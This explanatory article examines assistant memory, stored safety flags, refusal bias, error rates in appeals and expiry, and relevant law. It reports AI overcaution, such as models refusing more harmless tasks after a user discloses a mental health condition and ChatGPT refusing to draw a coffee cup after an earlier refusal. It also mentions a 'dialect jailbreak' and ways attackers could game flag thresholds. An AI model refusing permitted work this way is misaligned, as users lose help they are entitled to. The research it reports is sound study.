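Memory also had clear benefits. For Qwen and DeepSeek, it raised the average helpfulness of answers from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and their consistency with earlier conversations from 3.2 to 4.5.

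The loop behind the gap works like this:

1. A user mentions changing shifts, and the summary keeps the remark.
2. In a later conversation, the assistant takes shift work for granted while answering something else.
3. The user confirms it and adds a detail or, more often, lets it pass and gets on with the request.
4. The next summary records the shift work again, sometimes more precisely than before.

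The assistant's own guess can also start the process. The researchers told the summarising model to record only what the user said, but some summaries contained details that only the assistant had mentioned.

The timing supports this account. The two versions differed only in later conversations, after the assistant had replied, when users revealed an attribute in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without. In the first conversation, when there was nothing to remember, the rate was about 14% in both versions. Users' opening messages in later conversations didn't differ either.

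### Why the effect was twice as large as expected

To test whether replies and disclosures keep prompting each other, or whether a reply prompts one disclosure and has no further effect, the researchers continued the runs with memory for ten more conversations while another model edited the assistant's replies. This model removed every mention of one random group of each user's attributes and left mentions of another group unchanged for comparison.

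Users newly disclosed 58 of every 1,000 untouched attributes and 37 of every 1,000 edited ones, a reduction of 21. The researchers had also replayed single replies with and without the mentions to see how much each mention affected the user's next message. If the mentions had affected only that message, the edits should have prevented about 9 disclosures per 1,000, but the actual reduction was 2.3 times as large.

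The likely reason is that the assistant can't prompt another disclosure by later mentioning a detail the user never revealed. The ratio rose from 1.6 over the first five conversations to 2.3 over all ten, as expected if the effect builds up.

In a second set of runs, the researchers told the simulated users not to state their attributes and rejected any message that did. Removing the assistant's mentions of those attributes still reduced users' hints by twice as much as predicted.

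### Wrong guesses and refusals to answer

Only about 3% of the replies with memory carried forward a wrong attribute, but the errors tended to last. Every five conversations, the researchers had the model guess all the attributes again:

| What happened to wrong values that the assistant repeated | Users free to say anything | Users told not to state attributes |
|---|---|---|
| The user corrected them | 31% | 3% |
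| The summary stored them again, uncorrected | 45% | 68% |
| The model guessed them again at the next check | 33% | 52% |

To correct a mistake in an assistant's memory, a user usually has to reveal the truth, and so gives up some privacy. Even then, the assistant may keep using the old information. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that took an outdated postal code from memory although the email thread it was answering contained the correct one.

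Declining to discuss an attribute didn't help users either. Among simulated users told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had it. After a user declined, the model's next guess was right more often for the uninsured (41%, up from 27%) and less often for the insured (71%, down from 90%). These changes of 14 and 19 points add up to a 33-point shift towards guessing "not insured". The equivalent shifts were 30 points towards not being a citizen and 21 towards having a disability.

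Some shift in the assistant's estimate is reasonable when a user declines to answer. If uninsured people decline three times as often as insured people, a refusal triples the odds that someone is uninsured. But if 10% of users are uninsured, a refusal raises the chance only to 25%, so three out of four people who decline still have insurance.

The 33-point difference is also only an association, since the simulated users chose when to decline. They may also differ from real people in what they consider sensitive. Some of the loss among the insured could come from the model answering "undetermined", which the researchers counted as wrong.

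### Eight people and one instruction

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who discussed matters from their own lives with an assistant over 30 conversations. The assistant's access to its notes switched on or off every five conversations. Participants knew this would happen but not when, and the researchers asked them not to state eight attributes, including age, income and occupation.

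By the end, the model had correctly guessed three to six of the eight attributes for each participant. Across all participants, 31 attributes were first guessed correctly with memory on and 7 with memory off, and the count was higher with memory on for every participant. Seven of the eight participants had at least one attribute exposed that they didn't remember revealing.

The participants also left 80% of the assistant's mentions uncorrected, much as the simulated users had. Eight people are enough to suggest the direction of the effect but not its size, and the pilot didn't test whether wrong guesses persisted.

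The researchers weakened the loop with a short instruction telling the assistant not to state, assume or ask about particular values of a user's attributes unless the user raised the subject. For Qwen and DeepSeek, the share of replies that mentioned an attribute fell from 54% to 12%, and correct guesses fell from 58% to 53%, the same as without memory. Helpfulness didn't suffer, and consistency with earlier conversations fell only from 4.5 to 4.2. Removing personal details from the stored summaries reduced correct guesses slightly more, to 51%, but consistency dropped to 3.5 because the summaries had lost much of their useful content.

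These experiments concern personal attributes, not risk scores, and none of the simulated users faced a restriction. A similar loop could plausibly reinforce suspicion. If an assistant began a reply with "Since you often ask about lethal doses", the toxicologist would have no reason to object, because the statement is true. The next summary could then repeat it, still without mentioning the poison centre.

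But a risk profile may change an assistant's behavior without ever being mentioned in conversation. A user has a chance to correct an assistant that mentions their shift work, but not one that becomes more cautious without saying so. For a risk profile, the instruction that protects privacy would therefore also hide mistakes from the user.

### When one refusal leads to more

An earlier request can also change how an assistant treats the next one. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) tested this by hand in November 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.1. DeVilling opened 30 conversations by uploading a watermarked photo from a property listing and asking ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT refused, as its rules require, but then refused to draw a new version of the room as well.

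DeVilling next asked for pictures of a modern kitchen, a bedroom, a blue and gold pattern, and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of 120 of these harmless requests, but none of the 40 made in ten conversations without the photo. It wrote a piece of computer code every time DeVilling asked, so only pictures were affected.

The refusals showed no sign of fading over about ten minutes. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT's replies gave the earlier requests as the reason, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The comparison conversations contained neither the photo nor a refusal, so the test can't separate their effects. One person ran the test, and it covered one kind of violation on one website.

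Caution that builds up during a conversation could still help catch a harmful request split into innocent-looking parts. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a running risk score for this purpose. But in all 30 conversations, ChatGPT refused to draw a coffee cup, even though the drawing would not help anyone remove a watermark.

ChatGPT's caution in one conversation did not carry over to the next. After 30 separate attempts to remove a watermark, DeVilling had received no warning and seen no sign of extra scrutiny. DeVilling concluded that ChatGPT either had no account-level system or had one that worked over a longer period.

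That was a fair reading of DeVilling's test, but it would be wrong to generalise from it now. The test covered copyright, while OpenAI's account-level checks for cybersecurity and biology carry over between conversations. Starting a new chat may clear the effect of a refused watermark request but may not help a penetration tester whose account has a week of flags.

### What a disclosure does to later requests

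Stored information about a user can affect refusals even if the user hasn't broken a rule. In 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra found that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the age, sex, ethnicity and politics in an invented user biography. Other research from that year found that three leading models withheld information more often from users whose biographies suggested little education, weak English or a home outside the United States.

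The clearest recent test concerns mental illness. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents 176 harmful tasks and harmless counterparts to them. Some versions began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. Others added one more sentence: "I have a mental health condition." These are the refusal rates for two of Anthropic's models:

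| | No biography | Biography | Biography and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless tasks | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful tasks | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless tasks | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmful tasks | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |

With the extra sentence, Opus 4.5 refused 14 more harmless tasks and one more harmful task. That is a poor trade-off, although the model already refused nearly every harmful task and had little room to improve. DeepSeek 3.2 had more room, and the sentence raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 56.8% to 61.9%.

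The biography alone accounted for more than half of Opus 4.5's increase in refusals on harmless tasks. A taste for films is no reason to refuse a request, so part of the effect seems to be a reaction to personal details in general.

Yildirim also tested three models with sentences about a physical disability and a chronic illness, but these sentences did not consistently have the same effect. Mental illness may therefore matter in its own right. The cause could be stigma the models learned in training or a deliberate attempt to protect vulnerable people, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

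The effects were mostly modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The biography was also part of the prompt, not a real stored memory. The two are similar, but a company may add instructions about how the assistant should use a stored memory.

More caution can hurt someone with a mental health condition, depending on what the assistant does instead of answering. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

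Users rated example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Both averages are close to neutral, even though the researchers drew the examples largely from complaints. Across both groups, people expected the immediate effects to be worse than the long-term ones.

A disclosure can also prompt a useful referral to professional help. *Please Reach Out* (2026) found that the surrounding conversation changes how often models make such referrals, although the models often still respond to the severity of the symptoms.

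A user's stated race can also affect whether a model refuses a request. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. Each user was a male sales executive who said he was Black, White or Singaporean. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. Alibaba's Qwen3 never refused.

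Safety caution probably doesn't explain all of these refusals. Nearly 98% were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds. The White profile received 15 of those 38, more than any other profile. A user who has to ask twice still gets worse service, but Gemma may have misinterpreted the task rather than treated the user as a risk.

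Haq and Saldías also replaced the stated identity with an instruction written in African American English. Evasions fell from 630 to 116, which the researchers call a "dialect jailbreak". But an instruction in standard English with no stated identity produced only 95 evasions, so leaving out the identity explains the drop at least as well as the dialect does.

### Memories used in the wrong place

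In the tests by Yildirim and by Haq and Saldías, the biography had nothing to do with the task. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such irrelevant memories affected models' answers. They gave 18 models 200 questions, each with about ten stored memories. A question about health might come with memories of the user's schooling, and models did especially badly on this combination.

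The median failure rate was 53%, and individual models ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. When the researchers randomly swapped the memories between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the failures depended partly on which memories came with each question.

The researchers searched for combinations that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any of three answers misused a memory. The 53% failure rate therefore does not estimate how often models misuse memories in everyday use. If the three answers were independent, about 22% of individual answers would be bad (1 − 0.47^(1/3)). If all three answers to every failed question were bad, the share would be 53%. The true share for a typical model is between these two figures.

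A strict filter that passed on only memories closely resembling the question cut misuse of memories from 50% to zero on average, but it raised the share of cases in which the model failed to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. Letting a second model choose the memories was a better compromise. Misuse fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

Pulipaka and colleagues did not test safety notes, but the trade-off would be a problem for such notes. If a user threatened his brother-in-law and later asked when a pub closes, the strict filter would probably discard the note about the threat because the question doesn't resemble it, even though that note is what makes the question alarming. A looser filter would keep the note, but it would also keep a mistaken note about a novelist who is only asking for a recipe.

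Memory can also make a model less cautious, because innocent personal details can make a harmful request look legitimate, as Guo, Guo and colleagues found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026).

### Who gets flagged by mistake

If a classifier wrongly flags some people's language more often than other people's, a system that stores its flags will gradually build worse records for those people. Such uneven errors are an old problem in content moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 research in which models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the training data. They called fewer of these tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect.

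Recent safety filters can still block harmless prompts much more often in some dialects than in others. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters of image generators on five English dialects. A filter called PromptGuard blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than in standard American English. For another filter, the gap was 28.3 points for Chicano English, a dialect of Mexican American communities.

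The researchers added an equivalent amount of misspelling to standard prompts to check whether any unusual text would have the same effect, but misspelling did not explain the gap. However, Indian English showed almost no gap, and one image-generation safeguard treated harmless prompts in African American English about the same as standard ones.

Counting flags can make such a gap much wider. Suppose a company puts an account under extra checks after five flags in ten requests. This rule is invented, but the error rates are PromptGuard's:

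| | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked | 20.2% | 43.6% |
| Harmless users under extra checks, if errors are independent | 3.4% | 46% |
| Harmless users under extra checks, if the same users are blocked every time | 20.2% | 43.6% |

If errors are independent from one check to the next, a gap of about two to one in a single check grows to more than thirteen to one in account restrictions. Speakers of the standard dialect trigger the filter less often, so most of them don't reach the threshold for a restriction. The gap stays at two to one if the same users trigger the filter every time.

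Emotion detectors have a related weakness, which could matter if a company used them to look for signs of violence. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that one detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% on texts with little African American English to 60% on texts with a lot of it. The best-performing models also falsely detected anger and disgust more often in texts with more African American English. These models were not safety classifiers, so the numbers don't apply directly to those systems.

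Some apparent bias in language models comes from the choice of test sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined how language models classify hate speech. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers changed only the group named in each sentence, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the original gap came from the kinds of sentences in the test. But differences between groups in how often models missed real hate speech largely remained.

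Many of the false alarms on harmless statements about gay people came from slurs that gay people have reclaimed and use among themselves. A gay user who writes this way will get more flags even if the classifier ignores identity, so this is still disparate flagging. Teaching a classifier to treat the word "gay" neutrally would do little for this user, but teaching it to recognise friendly uses of a slur might help a great deal.

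## Correcting a flag and letting it expire

A crime novelist with a mistaken safety note in their profile might want to read the note, add that the murder plot was for a novel, dispute the conclusion that the plot makes them dangerous, or wait until the company deletes it. These remedies fix different problems. Someone can correct every fact in a profile and still get a high risk score, because the score is an inference from those facts. Expiry removes even mistakes that nobody notices, but it doesn't help the user before then.

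### Reading a record and correcting its facts

Americans have been able to read and dispute their credit reports since the 1970s. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that rejects someone because of a report must name the credit bureau that supplied it. The person can then get the report and challenge any entry. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must delete anything it can't verify.

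In a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission measured how often credit reports contain mistakes. With expert help, 1,001 people reviewed their reports, and 26% found a mistake that could affect their credit. The bureaus then changed at least one report for 21% of the participants, and about 5% saw their credit score rise enough to put them in a better risk category. Most mistakes therefore did not change a person's risk category, but people could find the ones that did only by reading their reports.

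A credit bureau can ask the lender whether a disputed debt is real. If the toxicologist writes to an AI company, "I work at a poison centre", the company would need an employment check to verify it. The company can confirm from the original conversation only that the toxicologist asked about lethal doses, which nobody disputes. A right to correct facts therefore helps least when the missing fact is why the user asked a question. OpenAI has not described any way for users even to read their safety summaries.

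### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

ChatGPT's age prediction lets people overturn an inference about themselves. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026 to find accounts that probably belong to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when it is usually active and how its use changes over time. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. An adult who spends every afternoon asking about school algebra might look like a teenager, even though every fact in the account is correct.

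When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it defaults to the safer setting. Since August, it has automatically moved these users to a separate version of the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this version, which limits graphic violence and romantic role play, among other things. Restricting adults when their age is in doubt is reasonable here, because they lose some content for a while, whereas a 13-year-old could come to real harm without the limits. A default ban would be much harder to defend.

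The age estimate can change at any time. OpenAI may move a user to the teenage version of ChatGPT after months of treating them as an adult, even if they gave their date of birth when they signed up. It then sends them an email and shows a prompt. Users can look up their age category in the settings, but they can't edit their date of birth there, and OpenAI doesn't describe any way to find out which signals led to the estimate.

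To reverse the flag, an adult must verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This process is fairly restrained, but the adult still has to disclose something private to fix a mistake, much as users do when they correct an assistant's memory. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the disclosure bothers many users more than the extra click.

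Once Persona has confirmed someone's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This is the best part of the design, because the classifier can't repeat its mistake. A risk flag can't be cleared the same way, because no document shows that a person is harmless the way a passport shows their age. Access to age verification also varies. OpenAI promised at launch that wrongly classified users would "always" have a simple way to confirm their age. Its help page still offers one to adults reclassified by an updated prediction, but others have to check whether the option works for their account.

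The only public error rate is for minors whom the system took for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that this rate was at times roughly 12%. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million teenagers. OpenAI's August announcement gives no accuracy figure. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the detection of teenagers who gave a false age among the unknowns.

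The missing number is the share of adults whom the system takes for teenagers. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users (an invented figure) and correctly placed 88 million minors, even a small error rate would affect a lot of people:

| Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version | Number of adults | Share of teenage accounts that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
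| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

Even in the last row, about half the accounts in the teenage version belong to teenagers. In the earlier example of dangerous users, where the flag had a 5% false-positive rate, only 0.18% of flagged users were dangerous. Because teenagers are far more common than poisoners, an age estimate is much better evidence than a danger flag from an equally good classifier.

### Appeals against bans

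A user who appeals a ban is also disputing an inference, but has no document that could settle it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" tell users about an enforcement action and its reasons. Users who think the action was a mistake can email the company or contact support, and OpenAI may then reassess the case. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the action, but it doesn't say whether it also removes the mistaken violation from the user's record. If the violation stays there, it could affect a later penalty, because OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses one.

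Some users apparently don't get a notice. On 8 November 2026, many people complained online that their ChatGPT accounts had disappeared, often without an email. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) (roughly, "Breaking: OpenAI starts banning accounts en masse") lists possible reasons such as shared accounts and the resale of free credit, which have little to do with whether a user is dangerous. But it also describes a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned earlier for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

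Banned users can lose their chat history, which is their best evidence for an appeal. A novelist, for example, could no longer quote the line that mentions the novel. Anthropic handles this better. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data.

Anthropic also publishes how many people appeal and how many succeed. The latest counts are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the older ones are in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a later update from Anthropic. The percentages follow from the counts:

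| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

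Neither percentage is an error rate, because users didn't appeal about 96.5% of bans in the first half of 2026. Assuming reviewers decided every appeal correctly, Anthropic banned 42,000 accounts by mistake if all the unappealed bans were correct, or about 1.2 million if those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since someone who opens 10,000 accounts to send spam won't appeal every ban. But some harmless people don't appeal either, because they give up or move to another chatbot. Reviewers can also uphold a wrong ban, particularly if they see only the alarming messages the classifier flagged and nothing that explains them. Some reversals may be second chances for people who did break the rules.

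The jump in 2026, when bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or reversed one mistaken batch of bans. A low reversal rate isn't reassuring either, because a company could get one by rejecting every appeal.

OpenAI's figures are harder to find. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government data requests and child-safety reports, but not bans, appeals or reversals. The company files separate data on complaints in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that this filing counts warnings as suspensions, so even a total of suspensions wouldn't show how many people lost access. Companies also fix some mistakes without an appeal. In June 2026, OpenAI restored a batch of wrongly suspended accounts in under three hours, according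 to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

Social media platforms reverse far more of their decisions. Since the EU's Digital Services Act gave users a right to complain, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These rates don't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes than Instagram, because most of the decisions concerned single posts, and people who went to an outside body presumably thought they had a good case. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, also warns that platforms define complaints differently, so their counts are hard to compare even with each other.

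### How long an old record predicts a new one

A company that can't tell which flags are wrong can still delete them when they stop predicting anything. Criminologists have tried to find that point for arrests. *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway, 2006) used police records of men born in 1958 who grew up in Philadelphia. It compared men who had an earlier arrest with men who had none, using the hazard at each age, the chance of an arrest among people who have stayed out of trouble up to then.

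Men who had recently been arrested had a much higher risk of arrest than men with no record. For men who had gone six or seven years without another arrest, the risk was only slightly higher.

*Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) studied about 88,000 people whose first arrest was in New York State in 1980. It measured how long they had to go without another arrest before their risk of one fell to the arrest rate of the general population of the same age. For people first arrested at 18, this took 3.8 years after a burglary, 4.3 after an aggravated assault and 7.7 after a robbery.

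The general population is an easy standard to meet because it includes people with records. The gap in risk between people with records and people who have never been arrested keeps shrinking but may not close, so someone has to decide how much extra risk is small enough to ignore. Risk also takes much longer to fall for people with long records. In a Dutch study, Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) found that young people with a first conviction resembled people without one after about ten years. People with many convictions took more than 20 years to reach that point or never reached it.

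The hazard can fall even if nobody changes. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people with a record have a 50% chance of a new arrest each year, and the other 500 have a 2% chance:

| Years without an arrest | High-risk people still in the group | Low-risk people still in the group | Average chance of arrest next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 26% |
| 3 | 63 | 471 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 16 | 452 | 3.6% |
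| 7 | 4 | 434 | 2.4% |

After seven years, the group is almost as safe as its low-risk members, because nearly all the high-risk people have been arrested again and left it. Time matters here only because each year without an arrest is evidence that a person is low-risk. An employer doesn't need to care whether the applicant reformed or was never much of a risk.

But a clean year is evidence only if an offence would have been recorded. In the New York data, someone who moved to another state, died or spent years in prison could look like someone who had stopped offending, which would make old records seem less predictive than they are. All these studies count arrests or convictions rather than crimes, which causes the problems described earlier. The American ones follow people who were young decades ago. The studies also provide little evidence about very rare crimes, where even a small remaining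 risk may matter.

Nobody has published an equivalent curve for AI assistants. A company could draw one by following users after a single flag and measuring how quickly their rate of new, confirmed violations falls to that of similar users who were never flagged. The right expiry period might be days for some subjects and months for others. But watching flagged accounts more closely would distort the curve, as extra patrols distort crime records, and a dangerous user who switched to another chatbot would look reformed.

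### Time limits in credit reports

American credit reports use fixed limits instead of a curve. Bureaus must generally leave out late payments, unpaid debts and most other negative information after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. Arrests also usually drop out after seven years, but criminal convictions can stay indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with the research on old records. The limits don't apply to reports for some large loans, large life-insurance policies and better-paid jobs, so old information can reappear when more is at stake.

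Congress also set when the seven-year period starts. For an unpaid debt, it starts 180 days after the borrower first fell behind, and selling the debt to a new collector doesn't restart it. A new missed payment goes on the report with its own time limit and doesn't extend the old one. By contrast, new activity can extend OpenAI's account-level checks.

Letting a flag expire can remove information that still predicts risk. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) studied the removal of bankruptcies from credit reports after ten years. People's scores jumped and banks gave them more credit, but they later defaulted more often than their old scores, with the bankruptcy included, would have predicted. Removing the record therefore cost lenders money.

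Keeping records can also harm the people they describe. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) studies a change in how long Swedish credit bureaus kept records of missed payments. One extra year on file lowered employment by about three percentage points. Being recorded as a bad risk can therefore make someone a worse one, because it becomes harder to earn the money to repay. An assistant's flag is unlikely to put anyone out of work unless their job depends on the assistant, as a freelance penetration tester's might.

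### What European law gives the user

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to opinions as well as facts, so it almost certainly covers a safety note about an identifiable user. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an accountancy exam script are the candidate's personal data. But it added that accuracy depends on the purpose of the record, so a candidate can't use the right of rectification to improve a wrong answer. A company could similarly argue that a note correctly records what the user typed.

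Article 16 lets people complete an incomplete record, including with a supplementary statement. This gives the novelist a good argument, because "described a murder plot" is true but incomplete. The user can also ask the company to stop using the note while it checks a disputed fact. However, the company could keep using a note to protect another person's rights, such as a note about a threat to a brother-in-law.

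Under the GDPR, a user can ask for erasure once the company no longer needs the note for its original purpose, but the law sets no fixed time limit. In December 2023, the Court ruled in two cases against SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, that such agencies may not keep a record of someone's release from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. SCHUFA had kept these records for three years, while the register kept them for six months. Safety notes have no comparable public register, so how long a company may keep them is untested.

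Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. On the same day in 2023, the Court decided the better-known SCHUFA case, in which a bank had refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An AI company might similarly argue that its bans are not automated because a human reviewer approves each one. If the reviewer nearly always follows the classifier, a user could argue that the bans are still automated decisions, although the ruling concerned two separate companies.

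In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case closer to a banned assistant account, involving drivers whom Uber had locked out of its app over suspected fraud. It found that Uber had not shown that human involvement in those decisions was much more than symbolic. Losing a livelihood is clearly a significant effect. European regulators' guidance also lists the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, so an automatic ban on a paid ChatGPT account plausibly qualifies. A single refused question about pesticides probably doesn't, and whether a long series of refusals would is untested.

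Where Article 22 applies, people can ask for human review and an explanation. In February 2025, the Court ruled on what counts as an explanation in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula was not enough. The account can, for example, show how different data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

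The GDPR lets member states limit these rights by law to prevent crime or protect public security, but a company can't declare an exception of its own. So an AI company could withhold a note during a police investigation if national law allowed it, but it would need a different justification for hiding every note from every user.

When a platform restricts someone's account, the Digital Services Act gives that person the right to be told why and to complain for free. The platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. It is unclear how far these rights apply to private chats. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its EU filing and states that users can challenge "certain" decisions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, because the company considers the rest to be outside the act. Users can also take disputes to independent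 bodies under the act, but not all of these bodies cover AI assistants. For example, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

### Social scoring and crime prediction

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring by governments and private companies since February 2025. The ban covers systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or predicted traits, if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did.

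Repeated flags amount to a rating over time, but when earlier chemistry questions lead to extra checks on later ones, the rating is used in the same setting it came from. If a week of security testing delays the assistant's answer to a request for a dinner recipe, the settings are arguably unrelated, though a short delay makes a weak case. The case would be much stronger against a company that passed its flags to insurers or employers. Whether a safety note counts as a social score at all is untested.

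The act also bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A note that records an actual threat is based on something the user wrote, so it probably falls outside the ban. A score that predicted violence from a user's age, mental health and hours of use would be much closer to what the act bans. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban generally doesn't apply to a private company that assesses customers in its ordinary business to protect its own interests, but it can apply if the company acts on behalf of the police. A company that chooses to refer users to the police falls between these two cases, and no ruling has settled whether the ban applies to it. The act's exemption for systems used only for national security or defence wouldn't cover a commercial chatbot.

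### Rules in the United States and Canada

The Fair Credit Reporting Act probably doesn't cover an assistant's notes. It governs companies that supply reports about people to others, and a business that keeps notes on its own customers for its own use doesn't supply such reports.

California's privacy law comes closer. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the inferences a company draws about a consumer are personal information that the consumer can ask to see, and Californians can also ask for corrections. These rights appear to cover a safety note, but the company may keep data it needs for security even if the user asks for deletion, and it doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. New state regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, though most duties towards consumers don't start until January 2027. The regulations apply to decisions about matters such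 as jobs, housing, loans, education and health care, so they wouldn't help someone who had lost a ChatGPT account.

Quebec has had a broader rule since September 2023. A company must tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means. On request, it must explain which personal information it used and the main reasons for the decision, and let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Quebec's law doesn't require the decision to have a significant effect. Read literally, it could apply to an account-level check, although a company may withhold information if disclosing it would hinder its own investigation of a crime. It is untested whether "decision" covers a single blocked answer.

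### Do visible rules help people who mean harm?

Each of these remedies could also help an attacker. If a company announced that five flags in seven days trigger extra checks, someone could send four risky requests a week, or 208 a year, without reaching the limit. A notice after each flag would show which wording to avoid. An attacker could also use the kind of explanation that the Court described in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which shows how different data would have changed the result. If notes expire after 30 days, someone who has made a threat and knows this rule can wait until the note about it is gone.

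The risk of revealing how a system works depends on how easily people can change what it looks at. Many American courts use a pretrial score with published rules, and publishing them does little harm because nobody can undo a past conviction. But a poisoner can reword a question in seconds, and a teenager who learned which hours of use look adult could use the assistant at those hours. So there is good reason to keep a classifier's cues secret, but much less reason to hide that a note exists, what kind of concern it records and how to dispute it.

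Keeping the rules secret also protects less than it seems to. A determined attacker can open several accounts, find the limits by trial and error, and lose little if the company closes one. The toxicologist has years of work in a single account and doesn't want to experiment, so the harmless user may know less about the rules than the attacker does.

Quick expiry is harder to defend for the gravest threats. In the arrest studies, robbery records took about twice as long as burglary records to lose their predictive value, which suggests that time limits should vary with the type of flag. A company could delete a vague flag about poisons within days but keep a flag for a specific threat against a named person for months, provided that a human reviewer had read the conversation first.
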